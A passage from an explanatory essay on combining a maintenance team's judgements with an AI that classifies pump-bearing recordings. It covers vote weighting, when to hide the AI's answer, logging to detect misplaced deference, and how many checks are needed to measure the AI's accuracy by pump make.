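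Following a somewhat weaker AI can also be practical. If the AI were right 80% of the time on every make, the best rule for combining it with the team would give only 12 more right answers per 1,000 recordings than the AI alone, and would require 3,000 human judgements. Teams may not achieve even that gain, since they would have to overrule the AI only when the weights favour a different answer. In three of the four medical studies, clinicians who answered first and then had the final say were less accurate than the AI alone.

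However, the AI's accuracy must be measured on recent cases of the same kind, judged by the same version of the model. People may also have evidence that the AI missed, like the user in Lange's argument. For example, a colleague who remembers that a loose cover was rattling during the recording has a good reason to overrule the AI. A bad feeling about the answer is not enough, because the weights already allow for people's general judgement.

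The weights also treat both kinds of error as equally serious. If missing a worn bearing could flood a station while a needless inspection takes an hour, the team should inspect whenever the AI or a colleague gives it serious reason to suspect a fault, even if more of its answers are then wrong. People who stop judging recordings may also lose the skill, a risk that Cabitza and colleagues raised but did not measure. They would then be less able to notice when the AI gets worse.

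### Rules for the team

Nobody has tested this whole design. The table separates the parts that have some experimental support from those that follow only from the arithmetic or from other findings.

| Choice | Rule | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers first | On the unfamiliar make, each person answers privately. On other makes, the AI answers. | Inferred. The closest test is the simulation by Cabitza and colleagues. |
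| What the AI displays | On the unfamiliar make, nothing until everyone has voted. On other makes, its answer and its record on that make. | Hiding the answer: tested by Ma and colleagues, but on individuals. Showing the record by make: inferred. |
| How to settle disagreement | On the unfamiliar make, the majority wins. On other makes, the AI's answer stands unless someone names a relevant fact it lacked. | Inferred from the weights and from Lange's argument. |
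| How to keep checking the AI | For one in ten recordings of other makes, a person answers before seeing the AI's answer. | Inferred. |

Hiding an AI's answer can deprive a team of some good advice, but the loss here is small because the AI's vote on the unfamiliar make would add only about three right answers per 200. Showing the AI's answer early could lose the team far more right answers if people gave it the weight it deserves on other makes.

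With these rules, people make 680 judgements per 1,000 recordings, 600 on the unfamiliar make and 80 as checks, instead of 3,000.

A private vote would not have worked for the original bid on the pumping station, because only the newest colleague knew certain things about that make of pump. For such a task, each person could write down an estimate and any relevant experience, and a facilitator could then ask about the facts that only one person mentioned. Córdova and colleagues tested a facilitator that encouraged quiet members to contribute, but the idea of collecting written facts first is inferred from the hidden-profile experiments.

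### A log that reveals misplaced deference

For each recording, the team should log the make of pump, the AI version, each person's private answer, what they saw before changing it, the final answer and the bearing's condition. It should also note why whenever someone overrules the AI.

The log shows how often people over-relied or under-relied on the AI for the recordings used as checks. The team can collect the same information for the unfamiliar make of pump by revealing the AI's answer after the vote and asking who would change their own. If people would switch as often for that make as for the others, they are probably deferring to the AI's general reputation and ignoring its record on that make.

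The team can also use the log to check for deference to rank. The newest colleague should be right in about 61% of the cases where she and the head of department disagree (0.28/0.46). If the final answer matches his in three-quarters of those cases, the team is probably following his rank, or has gone back to discussing cases before voting.

None of this works unless the team finds out who was right. If it opens only the pumps it thinks have worn bearings, it will discover its false alarms but not the worn bearings it missed. It therefore also needs to open a random sample of the pumps it judged sound, even though most will have nothing wrong.

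About 30 checked recordings of one make are enough to detect a difference the size of the one in this example. An AI that is right 55% of the time would get 20 or fewer right in about 93% of samples that size, while one that is right 86% of the time would do that badly in only about 0.5%. Detecting smaller differences takes many more checks. The team should review the results separately for each make, because a good overall record can make people easier to mislead when the AI is wrong, as it did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.
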